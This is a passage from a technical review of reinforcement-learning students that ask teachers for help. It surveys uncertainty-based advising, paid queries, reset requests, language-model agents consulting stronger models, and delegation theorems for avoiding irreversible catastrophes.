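- dropout
- a *variance network*, which learns to predict both the Q-value and how much the outcome varies

A variance network is an odd choice in theory for deciding when to ask for help. It estimates how noisy the task is, and neither more experience nor advice can reduce that noise, just as neither can make a coin toss predictable.

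Students had an advice budget of 2,000 and trained on four standard control tasks, with 15 runs each. The table shows total score over training, where higher is better.

| Task | No advice | Dropout | Ensemble | Variance network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balance a pole) | 1,166 | 1,212 | 1,254 | 1,463 |
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | −15,176 | −13,959 | −12,857 | −11,154 |
| Mountain Car | −11,712 | −11,506 | −10,818 | −10,906 |
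| Lunar Lander | 1,135 | 1,858 | 1,992 | 1,967 |

The variance network was significantly better than the ensemble in Cartpole and Acrobot, and about level with it in the other two tasks. Dropout was the worst of the three in all four tasks. The variance network may have done well because a student's targets keep shifting while it learns, and the network treats these shifts as noise in the task. Its estimate would then also reflect how much the student still had to learn. But Nuttall's comparison has no students with early advising, so it doesn't show how much any of the three methods gained from asking at the right time.

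The methods asked for advice at very different times. In Cartpole, dropout students used all 2,000 pieces of advice within 25 episodes, and their measured uncertainty kept rising after they had solved the task. Suitable thresholds varied widely between tasks, from 0.05 in Acrobot to 16 in Lunar Lander. This is expected, since multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the variance of the Q-values by a hundred.

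Nuttall therefore proposed an adaptive threshold. The student asks for advice when it is more uncertain than it was in a given share of recent states, and this share rises as its rewards improve, so it asks less often. The adaptive threshold performed about as well as the tuned ones and reduced the advice used with dropout in Cartpole by a third. But a successful student may end up asking in only the most uncertain 0.1% of states, and doing well in familiar states doesn't justify asking less in unfamiliar ones.

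Nuttall also tested whether the estimates were calibrated, meaning that a student's 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. On a simple prediction problem with artificial noise, the variance network was almost perfectly calibrated, while the other two were overconfident. For Q-values, none of the three was well calibrated, and most of their ranges were too narrow. Calibration didn't seem to matter much for learning speed. In Lunar Lander, the variance network's calibration error was five times the ensemble's, but their scores were almost the same.

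This overconfidence is more worrying for safety than the scores suggest. Nuttall measured the true values from the starting state at the end of training. Students begin every episode there, so it should be among the states they know best. The test doesn't measure how wrong the estimates are in states the student has hardly seen.

It also doesn't show directly whether students asked when they needed help. Testing that requires comparing the student's confidence with its mistakes, as the Atari experiments did by recording the teacher's hidden answers. The student followed the copy only when the copy passed its confidence test, but the copy still disagreed with the teacher in 15% to 46% of those cases.

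An ensemble can also fail to ask for help at the start of training. In Nuttall's Cartpole runs, ensemble students had sent about one query on average by episode 30, though they had barely begun to learn. New networks often give values close to zero for everything, so they may agree because none of them has learned anything yet. In RCMP's grid the heads disagreed most at the start, as intended, but a student can't count on this in a new task. If one of its first moves could lead into a trap, it might make that move before asking for help.

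## 2020 to 2026: paying per question, asking for rescue, and language-model agents

If each question lowers the student's reward instead of drawing on a fixed budget, the student has to decide how many to ask, and it should stop once the next answer is worth less than the reward it would lose by asking. *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016) applied such a penalty to a program that learned through conversation. The program could ask its teacher one question before answering, but it lost some reward if it did. This penalty stood for the patience of the people it talked to. Without it, the program would have had reason to ask every time, because the replies contained extra information.

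### When an answer is worth its price

Vandenhof (2020), in *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, made the query an extra action that the student can take in any state at a fixed cost. At every step, the student can use the best action it knows, try a different one to learn more, or pay the teacher. The algorithm, VOE/Q, chooses between these options using an idea from decision theory, the *value of information*. In its simplest form, this is the reward the student can expect if it chooses after hearing the answer, minus the reward it can expect if it chooses now:

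value of asking = average over possible answers of max_a Q(s, a given the answer) − max_a Q(s, a)

The student should ask if this value is higher than the price.

Suppose going left is worth 10 points, and going right is worth either 14 or 2 with equal probability. Without help the student should go left, since right is worth 8 on average. If it asks first, it gets 14 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 12. Asking therefore adds 2 points on average, so the student should ask if doing so deducts no more than 2 points from its score. Tsvilodub and colleagues' expected regret gives the same figure, because a student that goes left has a 50% chance of missing out on 4 points.

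The student can remember the answer if it will face the same choice again. It could also find out for itself by trying the action "right" once. The table gives the student's expected total reward over 20 visits, first with the values above and then for a case where the bad outcome is a trap that gives no reward on that visit or any later one.

| Plan | Right is worth 14 or 2 | Right is worth 14 or is a trap |
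|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 200 | 200 |
| Try right once, then keep the better action | 236 | 140 |
| Ask once, then keep the better action | 240 − price | 240 − price |

In the first case, the student learns as much from a single try as it could from the teacher, so it should give up no more than 4 points for the answer. In the second, trying right is worse than always going left, so the student should give up as many as 40. Experiments can replace questions at little loss only if the student can recover from them. But a student that doesn't suspect a trap will use the first column and refuse to give up 10 points for an answer worth 40.

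Such exact calculations are rarely possible in real tasks. Krueger, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied students that see their own rewards only on request, with a penalty for each request. They point out that computing the long-term value of this information is intractable even in bandit problems, where the student only chooses repeatedly among a few options, so students have to rely on rules of thumb.

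Vandenhof tested VOE/Q in a maze and in the Atari game *Freeway*. VOE/Q did better than the alternatives both with and without a teacher, and access to the teacher let students earn more total reward than they did with ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher's answer arrives before the student acts, so it can prevent a harmful action if the student's estimates give the student a reason to ask.

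### Learning what to ask

A lost student may need to know where it is rather than which action to take. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2022) had a simulated household robot look for an object, such as a mug in a kitchen, at the exact location its user had in mind. The robot could ask for a better description of its surroundings, a better description of its goal, or a subgoal about halfway along the shortest route.

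The robot first learned to navigate with detailed descriptions of rooms and objects. It then received much sparser ones, to imitate a robot that recognises less in the real world than in its simulator. During this stage, its navigation skills stayed fixed, and it used trial and error only to learn when to ask and what to ask for. The penalty was 0.01 for each move or request, and 1 for each step that remained to the goal if the robot stopped in the wrong place. A request was therefore worth making if it brought the robot a hundredth of a step closer to the goal on average.

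| Help | Questions per task | Known house, new starting room | Known house, new kind of object | New house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| Goal described once, surroundings at every step | 12.0 | 97.8% | 81.7% | 9.4% |
| Goal described first, other questions at random | 4.7 | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% |
| Learned questions | 4.8 | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| Learned questions, robot always reaches subgoals | 6.3 | 94.3% | 95.1% | 92.6% |

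The learned policy did better than asking questions at random in all three settings, so it had learned something about when each kind of answer was useful. But in known houses it asked too few questions, even though asking carried almost no penalty. The robot would have succeeded more often there with a description of its surroundings at every step.

In new houses it raised the success rate almost sevenfold, but the robot still failed four times out of five. The last row of the table suggests that the main problem was navigation. The robot often couldn't reach even a subgoal, and when Nguyen and colleagues gave it perfect navigation over these short distances, it succeeded 92.6% of the time in new houses.

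They also let the robot break subgoals into smaller ones. In validation tests, this raised the success rate in new houses from 21.6% to 33.5%. It lowered the rate from 86.9% to 83.2% for new starting rooms in known houses, where the robot asked for more subgoals than it needed. When they raised the penalty for every move and request to 0.5, the robot gave up immediately on every task.

The robot asked about its goal once, on its first step. It asked for most subgoals in the middle of a task, after it had tried and failed to reach the goal directly, so this help tended to come after a mistake. In these houses, a mistake only made the robot's route longer, and the teacher was a program that was always present and knew the best route.

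### Calling for rescue

Information is no use to a robot arm that has knocked its only mug off the table. It needs someone to put the mug back. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, wanted robots to practise for long periods without a person watching, and to call one only when they were stuck. Their method, PAINT, calls a state irreversible if the student can't get from there back to its starting conditions by itself. It works as follows:

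1. A neural network estimates whether the student's current state is reversible. If the estimate falls below 0.5, the student calls for help.
2. A person resets the task and labels the states the student has visited since the last reset. A student that is stuck stays stuck, so the person only has to find the first irreversible state. They check the state in the middle of the recording, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 checks.
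3. The network trains on these labels. The student also gives every action that led to an irreversible state a very low Q-value, as if it would receive slightly less than the worst possible reward forever.

In two simulated tasks, a robot arm had to put a mug on a target or insert a peg into a hole, and it could drop the object out of reach. PAINT learned the mug task with 80 resets and the peg task with 124, about one for every 25,000 steps. Across the object-handling tasks, it needed up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods. A method with no rule for requesting resets used only 10 but made no meaningful progress.

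In a third task, a simulated running robot could flip onto its back and be unable to get up. PAINT reached its final performance after about 750 resets, roughly as many as a method that received the correct label for every state. That method needed 3 million labels, while PAINT needed about 8,700.

Besides the resets, these students needed about 1,000 labels from the person in the mug task and 2,100 in the peg task, or between 13 and 17 per reset. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a lot. They warn that if the student meets its first irreversible states late in training, the network may fail to recognise them, which would greatly delay the call for help.

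They prove a limit on the reward a student can lose through errors in the network's estimates. If no estimate is wrong by more than δ, the loss is at most

2δ × (R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards, and ε is how far below the lowest reward the penalty goes. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and errors of at most 1%, the limit is 220. The best possible student would earn no more than 100, so the limit guarantees nothing unless the estimates are nearly perfect in every state, including those the student has never visited.

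A student using PAINT asks for help after it has made a mistake. The low Q-values steer it away from similar mistakes later, but it learns those values by getting stuck. In a maze with trenches, students learned better if they moved at random once they judged that they were stuck, because they encountered more irreversible states. This is sensible only if getting stuck does no harm beyond requiring a reset.

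The method therefore assumes that a person can always undo what the student can't. Dropping a mug on a carpet is irreversible in Xie and colleagues' sense, but it isn't a trap, because someone can pick the mug up. If the mug shatters, the student's call for help comes too late for anyone to undo the damage.

### Handing over control in unfamiliar places

A student in an unfamiliar environment has to recognise its limits without having tested them there. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem, YRC-Bench. The student first masters a set of training tasks without a teacher. It then faces different tasks, such as larger mazes, harder video game levels or blocks in new colours, and can call on a teacher that is good at them. At each step, the student either acts or hands control to the teacher, and it can take control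 back later.

The benchmark has 19 environments (3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks), and its teachers are programs. Each step under the teacher's control subtracts a fraction α of the teacher's average reward per step from the student's reward. The benchmark combines results for several values of α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.6 and the teacher earns 1 point per step, handing over leaves the student with 0.4 points per step, so it should hand over wherever it would earn less than 0.4 by itself. (This ignores the effect of each action on later steps.) At α = 1, a student that always hands over earns about nothing.

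The student can't practise with the teacher, so it has no direct way to choose a threshold for handing over. Danesh and colleagues simulate the handover on the training tasks, with the trained student acting as the teacher and a weaker version, trained on fewer tasks, acting as the student. They then use the rule that does best in the simulation for the real test. To make the weaker version weak enough, they need to know roughly how badly the real student does on the new tasks. They left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable simulation, so the results may make this approach look more widely usable than it is.

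They compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over. Some used the student's confidence in its choice of action, and others used a detector for unusual inputs. No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. In several environments, handing over at random, at a rate chosen in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods. Random asking had also beaten some rules in Amir and colleagues' experiments.

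Danesh and colleagues estimated the best achievable result by training policies with reinforcement learning on the test tasks, with the teacher present. These policies did substantially better than the best ordinary method in 10 of the 19 environments. Choosing among the ordinary rules by their true test results, instead of by rehearsal, made little difference except in two games. The main weakness was therefore the rules, probably because each relied on a single score and a threshold. But some of the gap may be impossible to close, because the comparison policies had practised on tasks that an ordinary student had never seen.

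In 15 environments, the policies trained on the test tasks did better when they saw the environment directly than when they saw only information from inside the student's network. Danesh and colleagues take this to mean that a student trained only to act alone doesn't develop clear signals of its own uncertainty. If so, confidence scores and disagreement between copies of a network may both be weak triggers for asking for help in new environments.

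Confidence scores did significantly better than the detector for unusual inputs in 10 of the 19 environments. This is some evidence against using unfamiliarity to decide when to hand over control, as Plaut and colleagues recommend for dangerous tasks. But the benchmark tested only one such detector and measured average reward. A rule that rarely hands over control can earn a good average reward and still fail to hand over at the one step where a mistake would be permanent.

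The student hands over control before acting, so the teacher can prevent a harmful action. If the student hands over too late, it loses at most one episode, because every task in the benchmark restarts.

### Language models that learn from failed attempts

In Zhang and colleagues' work on website agents, a small student model worked through a fixed sequence of tasks, trying each one alone first. If it failed, the system decided whether to pay for a stronger, more expensive teacher model to attempt the same task. If the teacher succeeded, the student trained on both attempts before starting the next task.

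Many calls wasted money because the teacher failed too. In one run on the easier of two benchmarks, the teacher failed in 41 of 87 calls. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a test that looks up the most similar earlier failures and uses them to estimate how likely the teacher is to succeed. The system doesn't call the teacher if the estimate is below about a third, unless it has too few similar cases to judge.

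They also trained the student on only a few steps of each attempt. They kept the steps in the teacher's attempt that the student was least likely to have taken, and the steps in the failed attempt that it was most likely to repeat. The table compares the complete method with one that calls the teacher after every failure and trains on whole attempts. DPO and SimPO are two standard ways of training a model to prefer one sequence of actions to another.

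| Benchmark | Training method | Teacher calls | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, 125 tasks | DPO | 87 → 65 | 37.5 → 40.5 |
| MiniWoB, 125 tasks | SimPO | 76.5 → 63.5 | 44.5 → 40.5 |
| TimeWarp, 150 tasks | DPO | 105 → 76.5 | 41 → 39 |
| TimeWarp, 150 tasks | SimPO | 97.5 → 77 | 50 → 46 |

On average, the method reduced teacher calls by 22.6% and the computation used to train the student by 52.1%. Zhang and colleagues call its success rates comparable, though they fell in three of the four comparisons. Students without teaching solved 30 and 14 tasks on the two benchmarks, so most of the benefit of teaching remained.

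The test for whether to call for help is a sensible way to save money, but it withholds help on the tasks that are hardest for the teacher. A person responsible for safety would probably want to hear about those tasks first. The help also comes only after a failed attempt. Failure is harmless on a simulated website, but on a real one the student may already have sent the wrong email or bought the wrong ticket.

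*SynAct* (2026) also asks its teacher about past attempts. It picks out the decisions that seem to have mattered most, up to a fixed budget, and shows them to a stronger model, which writes a reusable rule. The agent applies the rule when a later failure matches the same pattern. As with Maclin and Shavlik's typed rules from the 1990s, one piece of advice can cover many situations, and the agent needs no teacher after training.

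### Language models that ask while they work

A language model can also ask a stronger model for help before it commits to an answer. *Learning to Ask* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2026) first tested small models without special training on mathematics and programming problems, and found that they asked for help badly. They didn't ask more often about harder problems, and often asked less. Asking frequently made their answers worse, and many of their questions left out information that the stronger model needed, since it saw only the question.

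Kim and colleagues then trained a small model in three stages:

1. The model attempts each problem 16 times without help. If it succeeds 12 times or fewer, it earns a reward for asking about that problem, and otherwise for not asking.
2. A second small model learns to write the questions. It earns a reward only if the question makes sense by itself, the answer fits within a set length, and the first model then solves the problem.
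3. The first model learns to use the answers, while it keeps part of its reward from the first stage so that it doesn't start asking about everything.

The length limit exists because companies charge for stronger models by the amount of text, so a short answer to a precise question costs less than a full solution. The trained models achieved better accuracy for their cost than earlier ways of combining a small and a large model. In some tests they matched or beat a comparison method that always chose correctly which problems to pass to the larger model. The training rule is fairly cautious, since a model that solves a problem three times out of four still learns to ask about it. But the rule measures only how often the model fails, not how much harm each failure would do.

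In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate controller, ARIA, to decide when a cheaper model should consult a stronger one, and left both models unchanged. ARIA can start a consultation before each step, when progress stalls, or just before the cheaper model delivers its work. For each task, ARIA's reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a penalty for every consultation.

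At the default price, consulting at every opportunity deducts about a tenth of the value of a solved task. If that takes four consultations, each deducts 0.025 and offsets this if it raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. The table shows success rates with at most four consultations per task.

| Who decides when to ask | Fixing software | Command-line tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
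| Nobody (cheaper model alone) | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Untrained language model | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| Chance, with a similar number of consultations | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Fixed rule: every opportunity until the limit | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| Trained controller | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Nobody (stronger model alone) | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

Timing mattered most in fixing software, where the controller scored 20 points higher than asking at random times. The untrained model asked for help less than once per task, usually near the end. On the more varied command-line tasks, the controller did no better than asking at every opportunity, although it cost less.

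On 50 software tasks, the controller solved 15 more than the cheaper model alone and cost $10.61 more, or about 71 cents per extra task. Using the stronger model for every task would have solved another 7 and cost another $23.81, or $3.40 per extra task. Using the stronger model throughout is therefore worthwhile only if each of those extra solutions is worth more than $3.40.

When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the price of a consultation fivefold, consultations per software task fell from an average of 2.78 to 1.55, and the success rate fell from 48.0% to 29.3%. They recalculated their controller for the higher price from the original training data rather than retraining it, so one trained at that price might do better.

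Each consultation comes before the cheaper model's next step, so it can prevent a mistake, but earlier commands have already taken effect. The controller also has very little information about the danger ahead. It distinguishes only 24 situations, based on the stage of the task, whether recent output contained an error, and whether the model has already asked for help. It can therefore fail to distinguish a command that lists files from one that deletes them.

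The model sometimes ignored even well-timed advice. In software tasks, ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of the controller's remaining failures, and human reviewers confirmed that the advice in such cases was relevant and had reached the cheaper model. More than half of the consultations on these tasks came just before delivery, where the model ignored between 36% and 40% of the advice. Earlier work on action advising mostly avoided this problem by assuming that students always obey. In Danesh and colleagues' benchmark, a student that hands over control can't ignore its teacher, because the system carries out the teacher's action.

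## 2019 to 2026: delegation where a mistake cannot be undone

If a student in Danesh and colleagues' benchmark hands over control too late, it loses one episode and starts again. From 2019 onwards, a few researchers worked out what a student could do if it couldn't start again, and what kind of teacher it would need. They proved theorems about regret and catastrophe over a single lifetime. Their methods differ widely, but the student never explores at random between queries.

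### One fatal action in four

Suppose a task has 20 dangerous states, each with four actions, one of them fatal. The student visits each of these states 50 times, or 1,000 visits in all. Like Torrey and Taylor's students, it acts at random 5% of the time, and otherwise it picks a safe action. The chance of a fatal action on each visit is therefore 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. If the task can be reset after each fatal action, the student loses about 12 episodes. If it can't, the student's chance of surviving all 1,000 visits is 0.9875¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 in a million.

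Now give the student a teacher that never takes a fatal action and has a budget of 100 pieces of advice.

| Rule | Advice used | Chance of surviving 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 3 in a million |
| Early advising | 100 | At most 12 in a million |
| Importance advising | 100 | 12 in a million |
| Student asks while uncertain, on its first three visits to each state | 60 | 7 in a million |
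| Mistake correcting | About 38 | Almost certain |
| Student asks once in each state, then copies the answer | 20 | Certain |

Early advising may waste its whole budget on harmless states. Importance advising gives all its advice in dangerous states, but covers only the first 100 visits to them. Even a budget of 900 would leave the student unprotected on its last 100 visits, with a 28% chance of surviving them. The student that asks while uncertain does no better, because it stops asking once it is sure which action is good but still acts at random 5% of the time.

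Mistake correcting works until the budget runs out, after about 2,700 visits, but the teacher has to watch every visit. The copying student needs the teacher 20 times, whether it makes a thousand visits or a million. It is safe because it never explores in a dangerous state. Zhu and colleagues' football players did better when they gradually stopped repeating old advice, but doing so here would bring the risk back.

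Copying is safe only if the student recognises every dangerous state and the teacher is right in all of them. If the student overlooks one of the 20 states and explores there on 50 visits, its chance of survival drops to 53%. If it recognises all 20 but the teacher recommends the fatal action 1% of the time, its chance of survival is 82%. With a 10% error rate, this falls to 12%.

As Lin objected, a student that only copies also can't do better than its teacher. Suppose that in each dangerous state the teacher's action earns 5 points, another safe action earns 8, a third earns 2, and the fourth is fatal. The copying student earns 5 points on every visit. To find the action that earns 8, it would have to pick among three actions it has never tried, with a one in three chance of dying. With resets, the risk would be worth taking, because the student could lose an episode and still find the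 better action, which it could use from then on.

### A teacher that avoids traps

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a student can outperform its teacher without assuming that its mistakes can be undone. On each step, the student either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the teacher's action takes effect, and the student sees what the teacher did and what happened next. Kosoy credits the basic arrangement to Clouse's "ask for help" learner.

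In every state, the teacher must never take an action that leads into a trap, and it must take the best long-run action with probability greater than some small number ε. It doesn't have to know which action is best. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the theory had the much stronger requirement that the teacher be more likely to choose the best action than any other.

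In the example, a teacher that takes the 5-point action 90% of the time and the 8-point action 10% of the time would qualify. Once the student sees the teacher take the 8-point action, it learns that the action is safe and can choose it from then on. The student would have to delegate about 10 times in each state to see the better action, or about 200 times in all instead of 20, but it would then earn 8 points per visit instead of 5.

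Kosoy's student starts with a list of hypotheses, each describing how the whole task works and how the teacher behaves in it, so the student doesn't have to learn about each state separately.

1. At the start of each interval, the student draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and plans as if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis that it hasn't yet discarded. If there is one under which the teacher would never take this action in this state, the student delegates.
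3. After each step, it updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

The student can therefore plan from a single hypothesis, but it acts only if all the remaining hypotheses agree. This protection can fail, because the student may occasionally discard the true hypothesis.

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, not the teacher's. If rewards matter over a horizon of H steps, regret grows no faster than H to the power of ¾, and the number of delegations grows roughly as H to the power of ¼. Leaving constants aside, a student with a horizon of 10,000 steps would lose up to 10% of its reward and delegate about 10 times. With a horizon of 100 million steps, it would lose up to 1% and delegate about 100 times.

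The constants are large, though. With 10 hypotheses, four actions, an ε of 10% and recoverable mistakes that lose up to 10 points each, the limit on regret exceeds the total reward available unless the horizon is longer than about 350 million steps. This assumes that a constant Kosoy leaves unspecified equals 1. A student may do much better than this worst-case limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also covers only tasks with finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the student's settings depend on the horizon, which therefore has to be known in advance.

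### Assuming the worst about anything new

A finite list of hypotheses may leave out an important danger. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents a student designed for dangers that nobody has thought to describe. It can consider infinitely many hypotheses, even every world a computer program could simulate, and it doesn't need any situation to occur twice.

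A number β sets how pessimistic the student is. The student takes its hypotheses in order, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β, and judges each plan by its worst result under any of them. Suppose it can either stay on its side of a river, which is worth 5 points under every hypothesis, or cross a bridge that nobody has crossed before.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Value of crossing |
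|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 90% | 10 |
| The bridge holds, but crossing is slow | 8% | 4 |
| The bridge collapses | 2% | 0 |

Crossing is worth 9.32 points on average, so an ordinary student would cross. With β at 95%, the pessimistic student considers the first two hypotheses and values crossing at 4 points, so it stays where it is. With β at 99%, it also considers the collapse and values crossing at 0. With β at 85%, it considers only the sound bridge and crosses.

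A very pessimistic student would hardly ever try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a teacher. At each step, the student randomly draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the teacher, according to its beliefs. It then calculates the reward it would get by following that teacher in that world. If this exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, it lets the teacher act. At the river, it might draw the hypotheses that the bridge is sound and that the teacher would cross, and compare 10 points for following the teacher with its own worst-case estimate of 5. If it delegates and the teacher crosses quickly and safely, the other two hypotheses are refuted, and the student can cross alone next time. The student also delegates if every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

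Cohen and Hutter proved that the student's policy eventually does at least as well as the teacher's, and that the probability of delegating falls to zero. They assumed that the student's hypotheses include the true world and the teacher's actual policy, but the teacher doesn't have to be skilled.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. If β is high enough, the student will probably never cause such an event unless the teacher has caused it first. The designers don't have to define the event or know that it is bad, although the student's hypotheses must be rich enough to detect it. One of these hypotheses is a world identical to the real one except that the event ends all reward forever. Nothing the student observes before the event can refute this hypothesis, so a sufficiently pessimistic student keeps considering it and assigns no value to causing the event.

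The chance of failure is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability the student first gives to the true world, and c is the probability of the version in which the event ends all reward, as a fraction of w. If w is 1% and c is 10%, the student needs a β of 99.999% to keep the chance of failure below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the teacher act alone for a while first, so that the student starts with better beliefs. If this raises w to 50%, a β of 99.95% is enough.

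Since the student can't tell good novelty from bad, it also avoids harmless events that have never happened before. It can still improve on its teacher in familiar situations. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the teacher flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and one worth half a point. The student ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter expect the student to outperform human teachers by noticing reliable patterns that people miss, but they offer only informal arguments for this.

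They also point out a danger in relying on a teacher to step in, as mistake correcting does. A person who might never cause a complicated failure themselves could still fail to recognise a series of student actions that leads to one. In a dangerous task, it may therefore be safer for the student to ask what the teacher would do than to have the teacher approve its planned actions.

The student can't run on a real computer unless its set of hypotheses is very simple. The theorems also don't bound how long it will take to match its teacher or to start delegating rarely. A student pessimistic enough to be safe might delegate on most steps for longer than anyone is willing to help.

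*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the same pessimism to imitation. One way to keep a trained system close to a trusted policy is to penalise it for departing from a learned copy of that policy. But the copy's predictions are uncertain in unusual situations, so the system can exploit strange actions that the copy can't rule out. A pessimistic copy rules out anything the trusted person *might* never do, and asks for help when it needs to. According to the paper, this may require continuing human oversight.

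### Asking when no similar case supports the action

Weighing every hypothesis about the world is what makes Cohen and Hutter's student impractical. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced this with a judgment of similarity. They assume that if the teacher's action is safe in one situation, it is almost as safe in a similar one:

| (safety in x of the teacher's action for x) − (safety in x of the teacher's action for x′) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

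"Safety" here means the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and L is a constant that the student doesn't need to know. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should also suit a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, a good measure of distance has to put the two spots far apart.

The student's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities over all its steps, and its regret is the teacher's overall chance minus its own. The student never observes the probabilities, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't find out how close they came to a crash. It learns only from the teacher's answers, and when it asks, it takes the teacher's action.

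Similarity alone doesn't make this student safe. Suppose it has to get through a million steps with 1,000 queries. The situations it meets fall evenly into 10,000 groups, and each group has its own correct action out of two. The student can ask about at most a tenth of the groups and has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Even if only one mistake in 40,000 causes a catastrophe on average, the student has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved more generally that, in the worst case, a student whose query rate falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as its lifetime grows, even if its teacher never would.

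The student can avoid this result if it knows that the teacher follows one of a limited class of policies, such as operating on any spot above some fixed size. The class must be simple enough for a student to learn in a setting without catastrophes. For some classes, the situations must also be partly random, so that an adversary cannot choose each one exactly.

On each step, one of the candidate policies proposes an action. The student looks for the nearest earlier situation in which it asked for help and the teacher took that same action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the student asks for help. It also occasionally asks at random to learn which candidates are accurate. Knowing the class of policies limits how many mistakes the student makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be.

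This check solves the problem that earlier students asked only once at the cliff's edge. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's student would ask on every visit before stepping off, because the teacher has never taken that action anywhere nearby.

As the student's lifetime grows, the total risk it adds to the teacher's goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. Most of learning theory only requires the average loss per step to shrink, but a student that makes one mistake in every thousand steps could still be certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The guarantee is relative to the teacher, so if the teacher has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, a student that matches it has the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no teacher is almost always safe in it.

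In their work on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues used the same method for a student that also has to earn reward and whose actions determine which states it reaches. The student can lose reward by choosing worse actions than its teacher or by ending up in worse states, and Plaut and colleagues limited both losses. They believe this is the first such guarantee for tasks with traps and an unlimited number of states.

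The number of queries and the regret both grow roughly as T to the power of (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a state. Ignoring constants, a student that takes a million steps would ask for help on 3% of them if states had one feature, 53% if they had 10, and 93% if they had 100. With 10 features, it would have to take 10⁴⁴ steps for the share to fall to 1%.

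Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would greatly reduce the number of queries. Their student ignores the rewards it receives, so the theorem guarantees only that it approaches its teacher's level. Kosoy's student can approach the best possible policy because it learns about safety from the teacher and about reward from experience.

### Two sets of assumptions

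The table compares this work with most of the research on action advising.

| | Advice for faster learning | Delegation to avoid traps |
|---|---|---|
| After a failure | The task resets | The student has a single lifetime |
| Measure of success | Learning speed | Regret, or the chance of a catastrophe |
| Supply of advice | Often a fixed budget that runs out | A query rate that falls towards zero |
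| Between queries | The student explores at random | The student takes only actions it has reason to trust |
| Teacher | Better than chance | Avoids traps |
| Evidence | Mostly experiments | Theorems |
| Student | Often a large neural network | A restricted or idealised class of models |

The total number of queries can keep growing even as the query rate falls, so a falling rate differs from a budget that slowly runs out. With one feature, Plaut and colleagues' student would send about 32,000 queries over a million steps and about a million over 100 million steps, while its query rate fell from 3% to 1%. The student can never permanently do without its teacher, because it may meet a new danger at any time.

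Teachers must also be far more reliable when their advice is meant to keep a student safe than when it is meant to speed up learning. Mesto and Cruz's students benefited from a teacher that was right 60% of the time. If a student relied on such a teacher in the 20 dangerous states, and every wrong answer was fatal, its chance of survival would be about 4 in 100,000. A student learning for speed can make up for a teacher's errors with its own experience, but if it must not try the alternatives, it cannot find out that the teacher was wrong.

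Research on learning speed includes some theorems, such as those of Walsh and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues. Shihab and colleagues proved another for language models that advise students at a price. The student estimates how much advice would be worth on the current step, subtracts a margin for error, and asks only if the result is at least the price. If the margin is large enough, every query is worth its price, and each time the student wrongly doesn't ask, it misses a gain of less than twice the margin. Shihab and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't limit the loss in total reward. It also wouldn't protect a student that knew nothing of a trap, because its estimate would be wrong by far more than the margin.

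### Large learners and fallible teachers

Someone who trains large networks to learn quickly could reply that the theorems describe students nobody can build. Kosoy's needs a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and Cohen and Hutter's needs far more computing power than exists. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one. It also has to observe the state completely, know the class of policies its teacher belongs to, and do a lot of computation before it starts.

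The household robot in Liang and Cruz's study described each state with 12,288 numbers. If the robot used all of them as features, it would ask on more than 99.9% of its first million steps under the formula. An encoder could compress the states to a few features, but the robot's safety would then depend on whether the encoder kept the features that signal danger.

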